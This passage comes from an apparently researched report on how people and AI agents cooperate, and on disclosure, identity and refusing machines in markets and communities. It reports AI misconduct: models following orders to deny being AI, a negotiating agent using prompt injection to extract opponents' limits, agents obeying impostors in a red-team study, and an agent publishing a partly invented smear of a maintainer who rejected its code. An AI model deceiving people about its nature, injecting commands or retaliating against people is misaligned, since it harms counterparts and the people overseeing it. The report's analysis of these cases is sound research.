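| The same, with the moves of their past co-players too | 23% |
| The same co-players every round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding agreements to pay each other | 80% |

Reputation did only about half as well as repetition. Models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had defected in the last round. But they did little to reward cooperation. They cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history, so an agent in such a population has little reason to build a good record.

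The longer history lowered cooperation, although it should have helped because it can reveal whether a co-player's defection was a justified response to a cheat. Standing and stern judging both depend on that information. Showing more past rounds also lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. The newest models may do better, since the group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the much older GPT-4o.

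All the players in *CoopEval* were machines and none could refuse to play, so the paper does not show whether language models would hold a refusal against someone or treat a human's record differently from a machine's.

### When one bad machine discredits the rest

So far each agent has had its own reputation, but people also form opinions of machines as a type. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. Ezal either followed normal procedure or installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for missing a deadline.

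Readers then rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sabotage by one AI raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while sabotage by one human barely moved the rating of humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Even after the sabotage, readers thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

The difference may arise because people see all AIs as one kind of thing, as they do a single profession, but know that humans vary. In an earlier study with an unnamed assistant, Manoli and colleagues found that sabotage damaged the reputation of human personal assistants about as much as that of chatbots. Both studies measured opinions of a fictional assistant, so it is unknown how many real dealings people would refuse as a result.

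Judging machines by type also weakens each machine's incentive to behave well. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, an observer forms an opinion of a group by looking at one randomly chosen member. Suppose people judge 300 machines this way and help all of them if the one they see behaves well. Withholding help saves a machine 1, and receiving help is worth 3. A machine that withholds help has a 1 in 300 chance of being observed, so its own expected loss is 3/300 = 0.01, and the combined expected loss of the other 299 is almost 3. If people kept individual records, the machine itself would lose the full 3.

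The result is different for a developer that controls all 300, which would save 300 but lose 900 if it made them all withhold help. A model family's reputation could therefore deter the company that trains the model from withholding help, while doing little to deter one user among thousands. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, since nobody has measured how developers respond to such losses.

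Judging by group isn't always worse for cooperation than judging individuals. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' simulations of players who all help only those in good standing, cooperation was highest when players relied on the most widely shared opinions, even opinions about groups. Shared stereotypes caused fewer disagreements than private opinions of individuals. But stereotyping also made it easier for players who never help to take over, and it could spread and persist even where it reduced cooperation. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* assumes that people judge their own circle as individuals and everyone else by group. Most people would probably judge an unfamiliar AI agent by its group.

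When type is hidden, reputation can also end up with the wrong type, as when selectors credited humans with the generosity of bots.

### Agents without a record

An agent that everyone refuses cannot show that it is reliable. In the earlier example, where machines are less reliable than humans on average, an agent with a good outside option should refuse an unknown machine but accept one that has cooperated once. If every agent does this, no machine gets the chance to cooperate a first time, and the 40% that are reliable are refused along with the rest. *AgentReputation* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for AI agents that write and check software, lists this "cold start" as an unsolved problem.

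One way for newcomers to build a reputation is to start with small deals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes limiting transaction values and requiring oversight for low-trust agents, then loosening both restrictions as their reputation grows. It also points out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A machine seller with a hundred successful sales of phone cases has not shown that it will deliver an expensive camera.

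Suspicion of newcomers also has a rational basis when people can easily replace their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population whose members are randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma, equivalent to the two-sided donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

If players can't change names, defecting for one round against anyone who has just cheated is enough to deter cheating. But if new names are free, a player can cheat for an extra payoff of 1 and return under a new name. The only deterrent then is to treat newcomers worse. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to defect against them. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does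 substantially better.

The cost falls on honest newcomers and grows with turnover. If a share *α* of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, dues destroy a share *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would earn:

| Players replaced each round | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 14% |

Turnover could be very high among AI agents, since a user can start one for a single errand and then delete it. Software can also cheat and return under a new identity more easily than people can. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines an agent that can take the money entrusted to it, abandon its identity and rebuild a reputation under another, and concludes that reputation alone may fail if starting again is easy enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that swarms of cloned agents, or agents that swap the model they run on, could evade reputation systems in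 this way.

A buyer who is warier of an unknown machine than of an unknown human may therefore be reacting to how easily the machine could have abandoned an identity with a bad reputation. But dues, such as a lower price for its first few cameras, let a newcomer build a record, which it cannot do if everyone refuses to deal with it.

Entry fees can replace dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poorer ones out altogether. A fee that stops a company from launching thousands of throwaway agents might likewise be too high for someone selling one camera. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once.

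### Who carries a delegate's record

Suppose a machine seller takes the camera buyer's money and sends nothing. The seller's owner may have ordered this, the model may be prone to cheating, or someone may have configured the agent badly. The buyer usually cannot tell which, and each place to record the offence has a weakness.

| Record belongs to | What it catches | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
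| The person | An owner who keeps launching new agents | It blames owners whose agents disobeyed them |
| The model | A fault that appears under many owners | It blames every user for one owner's orders |
| The deployed agent | Repeated cheating under one name | The owner can replace the agent, or keep its good name and change the model |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the second problem from the agent's side, as unfair damage to the reputation of a trustworthy agent that carries out a malicious human's instructions. A record of the deployed agent is the easiest to keep, because it can be kept without knowing who or what is behind the name, but it is also the easiest to escape.

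A combined record of owner and model would avoid some of these errors. If one owner's agents cheat while running on three different models, the owner is the likely cause, but if agents running on one model cheat for many unrelated owners, the cause is probably the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. It also asks developers to announce significant changes to a model, so that others can recheck an agent before relying on its old record.

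This is harder when agents hire other agents. The seller's agent might pay a second agent to arrange delivery, and the second agent might hand the job to a third that keeps the camera. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no standard in use for verifying such a chain, so the buyer may have no reliable way to trace the theft to a person.

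## Disclosure, concealment and proof of identity

*Disclosure* means that a machine, or whoever runs it, states that it is a machine. People may cooperate less with a machine after disclosure. If they do, its owner has a reason to conceal what it is, so others have a reason to want proof of what they are dealing with.

### The price of honesty in 2019

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked tables and said "um" like a person. Critics demanded that it identify itself as a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested how such disclosure affects cooperation. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. The bot ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes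 prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Across partners labelled human and those labelled bot, people cooperated 46% of the time with actual bots and 41% with actual humans. Most of the difference came from later rounds, because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with bots held steady. But throughout the game, people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Bots that passed as human received more cooperation than real humans did. When people knew a partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points and matched cooperation between humans only late in the game, after cooperation between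 humans had declined.

The label had no significant effect in the first round. By the second round, participants had seen their partner's first move. The label "human" then multiplied their odds of cooperating by about 1.6, while a cooperative first move by the partner multiplied them by about 2.7.

In the donation game used earlier, helping gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper. If the other player helped the machine ten percentage points less often, the machine would lose 0.3 per encounter and the other player would save 0.1. In the actual experiment, though, people may not have gained by cooperating less, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

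### How later experiments changed the picture

Later work suggests that the ten-point loss was specific to that setting. The experiments described earlier found no clear drop in cooperation when people could talk to GPT-5.2, when they could not single out the bot in their group, or when they faced agents with the fair persona.

Disclosure can eventually help, as it did for the labelled bots that selectors came to prefer. There was no such recovery in fifty rounds with S++, perhaps partly because of how the algorithm works. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, and it seeks mutual cooperation less as that estimate falls. The estimate fell furthest when the bot disclosed its type. A wary participant could therefore face a bot that no longer sought cooperation, which would seem to justify the wariness.

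In the bargaining game with labelled players, however, those labelled AI still earned less after ten rounds. A machine's owner who wants to know how much disclosure will reduce earnings needs an estimate for the particular kind of deal, covering both a first meeting and a tenth.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The most direct argument for a duty to disclose is consent. People may confide in a machine, or trust its advice, when they would not have done so if they had known it was a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that the people affected should decide whether machines may pass as human, but a machine can't ask for that permission without revealing what it is. They suggest that people might instead agree on a general policy in advance, as orchestras did when they agreed to hold auditions behind a screen so that juries could not favour men.

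The comparison with a blind audition is imperfect. The jury knows about the screen, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a hidden machine may violate respect and dignity in a way that a hidden violinist does not. A closer match would be a marketplace that announces that any trader may be a machine, without saying which ones are. Everyone who enters agrees to the uncertainty, and no one has to lie. It is unclear whether this preserves cooperation, since the mere possibility of AI involvement did harm in one of the experiments described earlier but not in another.

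A second reason for disclosure is that people can't learn how machines behave if they don't know when they are dealing with one. When bots were unlabeled, selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans. But labels can also lead people to the wrong conclusion, as when sabotage by one AI assistant made readers think worse of AIs in general.

Supporters also cite accountability, but it is a better argument for identifying the agent and its owner than for disclosing that the agent is an AI. A buyer who has lost money to a program needs to know who runs it, and an "AI" label doesn't include that information.

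Opponents of disclosure can argue that it reduces cooperation. Much of this loss comes from beliefs that might change if people had good experiences with machines they knew to be machines, so hiding machines preserves the prejudice that motivates hiding them. But the possibility of later change does little for someone whose agent is negotiating today and who loses out if others offer it worse terms.

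Voluntary disclosure hurts honest owners most, because they bear the disadvantage of disclosing while others hide that their agents are machines. The population described earlier has 800 humans, 80% of them reliable, and 200 machines, 40% of them reliable. Reliable counterparts cooperate 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%. Suppose only the reliable machines disclose.

1. The 80 machines that disclose cooperate 90% of the time.
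2. The 120 unreliable machines mix with the humans. Of these 920 unlabelled counterparts, 640 are reliable, or about 70%.
3. An unlabelled counterpart therefore cooperates 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 30% ≈ 72% of the time.

A camera buyer that still demands a discount from every declared machine would penalise the most reliable sellers. If buyers noticed and began to favour declared machines, unreliable ones could start declaring themselves too, and the label would no longer indicate reliability. A rule requiring machines to declare themselves avoids this unfairness only if somebody can enforce it.

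### When hiding pays

Let *d* be what a machine loses by disclosing, *p* the chance that it is caught if it hides, and *S* the sanction, meaning everything it loses when caught. A machine that cares only about its payoff will hide if

*pS* < *d*

If a machine caught hiding only gets the treatment it would have had by disclosing, then *S* equals *d*, and the machine does better by hiding unless detection is certain. To deter hiding, the sanction *S* must be at least *d*/*p*.

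As a rough illustration, the AI label cost £0.154 a round in the bargaining game (*d*), and people in the group chats judged 31.7% of machines to be AI (*p*). With these values, the smallest sanction that removes the gain from hiding is £0.154/0.317 ≈ £0.49.

| Chance of being caught | Sanction needed per round |
|---|---|
| 100% | £0.15 |
| 31.7% | £0.49 |
| 5% | £3.08 |
| 1% | £15.40 |

These figures come from different studies, and nobody has measured both in the same setting. The bargainers saw labels that the experimenters had assigned, while the people in the chats had no reason to suspect a machine and nothing to gain by spotting one.

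The larger difficulty is that suspicions are often wrong. The people in the chats also judged 27.6% of humans to be AI. If a platform charged a £0.49 fine each time a partner took someone for an undeclared machine, a human would lose about £0.13 a round on average, almost as much as the label costs a machine. With 800 humans and 200 hidden machines, the platform would fine about 221 humans and 63 machines, so 78% of those fined would be human.

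Humans lose money when they are mistaken for machines, even if nobody fines them. Every player labelled AI in the bargaining game was a person, so the £0.154 directly measures this loss. At a false alarm rate of 27.6%, it comes to about £0.04 a round. Humans cannot avoid the loss by truthfully saying they are human, because a hidden machine would say the same.

A sanction can be based on better evidence than a partner's impression. An inspector who examines the software behind an account might catch only one hidden machine in twenty but accuse no humans, and a penalty of just over £3 would then be enough. But the penalty has to reach the owner. If the owner can delete the agent and relaunch it under another name, they have little to lose, so the agent's *S* is small even if the rules set a large fine.

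### Asking the machine

The easiest way to find out whether a counterpart is a machine is to ask it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should state plainly that it is an AI whenever a user asks directly, whatever role it is playing. They define "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which needs a true answer, and "Are you a maths tutor?" as a question about a role, which a machine can truthfully fill.

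They prefer training a model to answer honestly over relying on labels in the interface, because a business that builds a model into its phone line can leave the label out. The safeguard would then be part of the model on any website or phone line. Watermarks and other marks of origin help identify a recording afterwards, but they are still difficult to check in live speech.

To see whether existing models do this, Gausen and colleagues asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text cases per model. For the two models that could handle speech, they also asked the question in six synthetic voices. They counted evasive answers as failures.

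- As ordinary assistants, most models disclosed nearly every time. The exception was EVI, from the voice-AI company Hume.
- With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most text models disclosed less than half the time.
- With instructions never to admit to being an AI, every model disclosed in under 1.5% of text cases.

Adding the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" still left disclosure below 25% when other instructions forbade it. OpenAI's GPT-4o was more likely to disclose when using voice, but voice had no consistent effect on EVI. The experiment covered only single questions in English, and newer models may be better at resisting instructions to hide that they are AI.

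A counterpart's admission that it is a machine is therefore much better evidence than a claim to be human. Suppose that 20% of counterparts are machines, and that every human and every machine that fails to disclose claims to be human.

| Share of machines that admit it when asked | Chance that a counterpart claiming to be human is a machine |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 20% |

Asking a counterpart whether it is a machine provides almost no information when nearly all machines are instructed to lie. Asking works best on machines whose owners never meant to deceive anyone.

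Disclosure on request also depends on somebody thinking to ask. A parent who hears a cloned voice claim that their child has been kidnapped is unlikely to wonder whether the caller is software. Gausen and colleagues considered a universal code phrase that would force any model to identify itself, but decided against it, partly because attackers would know which phrase to train a model to ignore. They suggest training models to always be honest about being an AI, while letting businesses change the model's style and persona. A separate filter could catch false answers before they reach the user, though an attacker may be able to trick it.

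### Signed identities

An agent can offer stronger evidence than its word by proving that it holds a secret key. A typical exchange works like this:

1. A registrar checks who owns the agent and publishes a public key for it. The agent keeps the matching private key.
2. A counterpart sends the agent a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The agent signs the number with its private key.
4. The counterpart checks the signature against the public key, and checks that the registrar has not cancelled it.

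Because the number to be signed is new, an impostor can't reuse an old signature. A valid signature shows that it came from whoever controls the registered key, so a cheated buyer has somewhere to complain. It does not show that the agent is honest, or that its owner hasn't replaced the model since registration. A missing signature doesn't show that a counterpart is human, because a machine can conceal what it is by not signing.

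A key can also fail to identify the agent using it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that agents often act under shared or borrowed credentials, which makes it impossible to tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. The ten principles, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in October 2026, would give each agent an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for temporary, easily withdrawn permissions and a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

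Agents also have to check the identities that others present, because the name beside a message doesn't prove who sent it. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email and chat accounts. The agents were vulnerable to impersonation, and some carried out instructions from people who were not their owners. The setup did not follow security advice from the makers of the agent software, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

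### Proof of personhood

A *proof-of-personhood credential* lets people prove that they are human. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential, for example by using an identity document or a body scan. The holder can then show a website that they have a valid credential, and cryptography can keep the website from learning who they are. It can also give the holder a different pseudonym at each website, so that a shop can ban someone who cheats without tracking that person on other sites.

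Such a credential would let a human whom others mistake for a machine prove otherwise without meeting them in person. If each person could get only one, it would also stop cheats from returning under new names. Friedman and Resnick proposed this limit as a remedy for pseudonyms that are easy to replace.

The credential proves that a person once obtained it, but not that the same person is choosing the moves now. Someone might give it to their own shopping agent for convenience, or rent it to a stranger's. The inequality for concealment gives the most a machine's owner would pay for it. If passing as human is worth £0.154 a deal, a borrowed credential is worth up to £154 over a thousand deals, less the expected cost of being caught. Many people might accept less than that, particularly if they have little use for the credential themselves. The issuer could make lending riskier by cancelling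 credentials that show up in too many places at once, but this would also cancel those of some busy people who hadn't lent them.

People without a credential face a different risk. If sellers start to treat a missing credential as a sign of a machine, they will wrongly flag anyone who lacks the right documents or objects to a body scan every time that person trades.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
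|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI", in answer to a question | The counterpart is probably a machine | Who runs it |
| "I am human", in answer to a question | Very little, if machines may have orders to lie | Whether the counterpart is a machine |
| A valid agent signature | The counterpart controls a registered key | Which model is running, and whether it will cooperate |
| A valid personhood credential | A human obtained it | Who, or what, is using it now |

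None of the four indicates how the counterpart will behave, which is what an agent choosing between cooperation and refusal most needs to know. A signature or a persistent pseudonym can at least link the counterpart to a record of its past conduct.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in making disclosure compulsory. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty applies when four conditions hold together:

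- The system counts as an AI system under the Act.
- Its design allows a genuine two-way exchange.
- It communicates with the person directly and not through a human intermediary.
- The other party is a natural person, whether a consumer or a professional.

The notice must come at the start of the first interaction. According to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a system must also disclose clearly that it is an AI when a user asks, and "I am a digital assistant" is too vague. The EU is therefore stricter than Gausen and colleagues, who would let a model stay in character until someone asks.

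The Commission approved its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. The *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated in November, describes them as adopted and lists the translations. The guidelines are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, but the Article 50 duty is. According to the law firm Cobalt, a separate law postponed other parts of the Act in July but did not change the Article 50 date.

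The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) covers AI agents even if their makers did not build them mainly for conversation. Lawyers from the firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* shortly before the duty took effect, explain that the guidelines cover any agent that can deal with a person while it negotiates, makes purchases or handles correspondence. The guidelines also cover the echoborg, a person who speaks a machine's lines. A conversation through a human intermediary falls outside Article 50(1) only if that person really assesses what the AI suggests, rather than copying and pasting its answers. This test is close to this report's definition of type, which depends on who chooses the action.

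A breach of Article 50(1) can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppose that a provider's agents make 10 million deals a year and each deal is worth €0.15 more if the agent passes as human. Concealment then gains €1.5 million a year, so a €15 million fine would remove the incentive if the yearly chance of incurring it were above 10%. But the party that gains may not be the one that is fined. Article 50(1) binds the provider, while the business or customer using the agent gets the better deal and can instruct it to pose as Jane. To comply, a provider needs a model that disobeys such instructions, but the models that Gausen and colleagues tested followed them.

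The United States relies on state laws that vary in scope. California's BOT Act, which dates from 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that discloses what it is does not violate the act. Utah's 2024 law, as first enacted, required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer asked. The California act therefore does not require disclosure from a bot that chats without trying to sell anything or influence votes, but the EU would.

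At the federal level, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative imposes no duty to disclose. It launched in February 2026, and its aims include voluntary guidelines and open-source protocols for agents (Mondaq, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*). A concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, and Booth and colleagues (2026) followed it with the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Demonstrations and a practice guide are still to come. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre in charge of the wider initiative had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

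### When both sides are machines

Disclosure law is meant to protect people, so Article 50(1) doesn't cover communication purely between machines. When the camera-buying agent contacts a shop's sales program, neither has to tell the other what it is. But an agent on an open marketplace often can't tell who will read its message, and Stibbe's lawyers say that its provider must then have it identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. Many machines will then receive notices meant for people, and an agent that discriminates against machines can learn from such a notice that the sender is one, without having to detect this itself.

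*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists among its concerns that it is becoming less safe to assume the other party is human. Some systems depend on that assumption. Walmart's human-verification checks stopped a shopping agent that the company wanted to admit. A sales program built for human customers might hold a camera for anyone who asks. This works while each customer asks about one or two, but a buying agent could reserve fifty and cancel forty-nine. If the program also gives people better terms than machines, an agent that passes as human gets those terms too.

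Who can correct this depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- *Singular governance*, where one organisation controls every agent. It can issue all the identities itself, so no agent needs to guess what another one is.
- *Federated governance*, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. A marketplace of this kind could make a signed identity a condition of entry and expel agents that lie about their type.
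- *Open environments*, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Nobody there can make every counterpart sign.

The camera buyer may trade in all three. In a marketplace with signed identities, it can reasonably be suspicious of a seller that refuses to identify itself. On the open internet, a seller that doesn't identify itself could be a private individual who has never heard of agent credentials, a shop with old software or a machine posing as a human.

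## Which rule should an agent or a platform follow?

On the open internet every agent has to set its own policy towards machines, while a platform can set one for everybody who uses it. Most of the options come down to five rules:

- *Ignore type*: deal with humans and machines on the same terms, with the same checks.
- *Verify machines more*: offer both the same terms, but make machines pass an extra check first.
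- *Conduct alone*: accept counterparts with a good record and refuse all others, whatever they are.
- *Require a responsible person*: refuse a machine unless somebody traceable answers for it.
- *Refuse all machines*.

| Rule | What the agent must know | Whom it protects | Who suffers from its mistakes | How others can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore type | Nothing about the counterpart | Honest machines, and people who seem like machines | The agent, when it deals with a cheat | One owner sends hundreds of offers |
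| Verify machines more | Who is a machine, and how to check it | The agent, without shutting out honest machines | Owners of honest machines, who wait or pay | Pose as human, or pass the check and then cheat |
| Conduct alone | Each counterpart's record | The agent, and anyone with a good record | Honest newcomers of both types | Build a record on small deals, or drop a bad one by changing names |
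| Require a responsible person | Who is a machine, and who answers for it | Victims, who have somebody to pursue | Owners who can't prove who they are, or have good reason not to | Put forward a person with nothing to lose |
| Refuse all machines | Who is a machine | Places meant for people | People who seem like machines, and people who rely on one | Pose as human, or hire a human to pass on the machine's lines |

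An agent can follow a rule that ignores whether its counterpart is human or machine, or one that judges the counterpart by its conduct, without being able to tell the two apart. The other three rules require the agent to identify the counterpart correctly, and all three give machines a reason to pass as human.

### Two hundred offers for one camera

Suppose the camera buyer announces what it wants and gets 200 offers, 190 from machines and 10 from humans. As before, 80% of the humans and 40% of the machines are reliable. Reliable sellers deliver 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%. The buyer pays 1 for a camera that is worth 3 to it if it arrives. The offers look alike, so the buyer picks at random among the sellers its rule allows.

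Three of the rules need further assumptions, which are only illustrative:

- Verifying a machine costs the buyer 0.1, and each machine passes as often as it would deliver. If one fails, the buyer picks again.
- Half of the sellers of each type have made three earlier sales. A buyer that goes by conduct accepts only those that delivered all three times.
- A traceable owner stands behind 60% of the reliable machines and 20% of the unreliable ones.

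| Rule | Sellers left | Chance that the camera arrives | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore type | 200 | 55% | 0.66 |
| Verify machines more | About 113 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Require a responsible person | About 78 | 71% | 1.13 |
| Refuse all machines | 10 | 78% | 1.34 |
| Conduct alone | About 32 | 87% | 1.61 |

Judging sellers by their conduct works best here, and about 29 of the 32 sellers that remain are machines. But this rule excludes 42 reliable sellers, four of them human, only because they are new. If no seller had a record, the buyer would do best to refuse all machines.

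That result depends on correct labels. If the buyer has to guess each seller's type from a chat, with the 71% accuracy estimated earlier for a strong judge, it turns away about three of the ten humans and lets in 55 machines. Its average gain falls to 0.70, barely more than it would get by ignoring type. Asking sellers what they are may not help either. Because there are so few humans, if just ten unreliable machines claim to be human, they make up half of the apparent humans, and the gain drops to 0.62, less than the buyer would get by ignoring type.

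A platform that ignores whether sellers are human or machine still has to limit how many offers each owner can make, because an owner who runs 100 of the 200 sellers would otherwise get half of the sales.

### Machines that bargain differently

Machine sellers also differ in how they bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, led from MIT, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in how they bargained came from their instructions.

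Warm agents, whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often but got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding a command in a message so that the model reading it obeys. The command made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. If an opponent then proposed anything worse, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition.

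The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation and kept its notes from its opponents. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for opponent satisfaction. A buyer that refuses all machines avoids the agent that steals its price limit, but also gives up one of the best partners in the field.

Injection is also a poor reason to single out machines. A human seller can paste the same command into a message, so a buyer that runs on a language model needs to guard against it whoever is writing.

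### A refusal and its aftermath

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. This was routine, because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. Shambaugh gives a first-hand account of the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

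The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words, partly based on invented details, that accused him of insecurity and prejudice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the message the agent left for Shambaugh: "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his.

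The agent's slogan sums up the case for going by conduct alone. But the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. He was choosing someone to teach, and he thought the effort would be wasted on a program that wouldn't stay. (Judging only the code would have led to the same decision, because the maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.)

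The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had not ordered the post or read it beforehand. They said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. Its instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an order not to stand down. The agent was active for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

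### The argument for refusing machines

The argument for refusing all machines has four premises:

1. Machines can send offers, applications and code at almost no cost, and each one takes up somebody's time.
2. Machines make it cheap to manipulate people.
3. When a machine does harm, there is often nobody to hold liable.
4. Some places exist so that people can meet or learn, and machines defeat that purpose.

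**Volume.** Fake accounts burden small communities. In *Strategies for filtering spam / AI user accounts?*, a volunteer reports that one forum sometimes gets ten fake registrations a day. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, aphyr describes helping to run a social media server for about 600 queer people in the leather community. Applicants write a sentence or two about themselves, and for almost six years this kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then a plausible application, probably written by a language model, got through, and within hours the new account was advertising a market report on graphene batteries.

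The usual objection is that a platform can limit volume without checking whether an account is human or machine. Tim Bray, replying to aphyr, says that the server CoSocial.ca charges $50 a year, which he thinks no existing spam business could survive. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that humans may only watch, so it could hardly refuse machines. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts there had written 32% of all comments, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Such limits need enforcement, though. *Form Without Function* (2026), another analysis of Moltbook, found that hard constraints changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but that they largely ignored softer guidance.

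Volume can still justify refusing machines when each submission takes a long time to judge. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to read a submission and a good one saves five hours of work. Reading saves time overall only if more than one submission in ten is good. If 20% of human submissions are good but only 2% of machine submissions are, the reviewer should refuse the machine submissions unread, unless there is a quicker way to pick out the good ones.

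**Manipulation.** The agent MJ Rathbun tried to damage the reputation of Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, to get its code accepted, and it did the research and writing faster than a person could have. Refusing the agent didn't protect Shambaugh, because it published the attack after the refusal, on its own website, where matplotlib's rules didn't apply. People who turn machines away are as exposed to this kind of pressure as people who deal with them, perhaps more.

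A person who smears a volunteer risks their own reputation. Shambaugh points out that the agent had no such stake, since its owner can edit or copy it endlessly and outsiders could not trace it. This problem is serious, but it is a better argument for requiring a responsible person than for refusing every machine. Shambaugh himself calls for rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership.

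Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* partly follows this rule. It bars bots and agents from dealing directly with the project. People may use AI to understand the code, look for solutions or translate their comments, but they must understand and take responsibility for what they submit. The weak point of any rule that relies on a named owner is that the name is hard to check. Anybody can run an agent like MJ Rathbun on a home computer without registering it. A platform that can't verify owners has to either refuse nearly all machines or accept whatever names it is given.

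**Places meant for people.** The premise that some places are meant for people is the most direct support for refusing machines as such, because it holds however well they behave. A machine that writes flawless code still takes a beginner's exercise away from a beginner, and a polite machine still can't belong to a community of people with a shared life. But the premise covers only some places. It doesn't apply to the camera buyer, which gets what it came for even if a program sells it the camera.

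### The argument against refusing machines

Opponents of refusal say it gives up good deals, harms the people whom machines represent, shuts out people who seem like machines, and may wrong the machines themselves.

A selector who never chose bots in the partner-choice experiment would have lost about a third of their earnings. In a market, the loss also depends on how many humans are left to deal with. Suppose asking prices for the camera are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of *n* prices then averages 100 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars.

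| Sellers left | Average lowest price |
|---|---|
| 200 | $100.50 |
| 32 | $103 |
| 10 | $109 |
| 2 | $133 |

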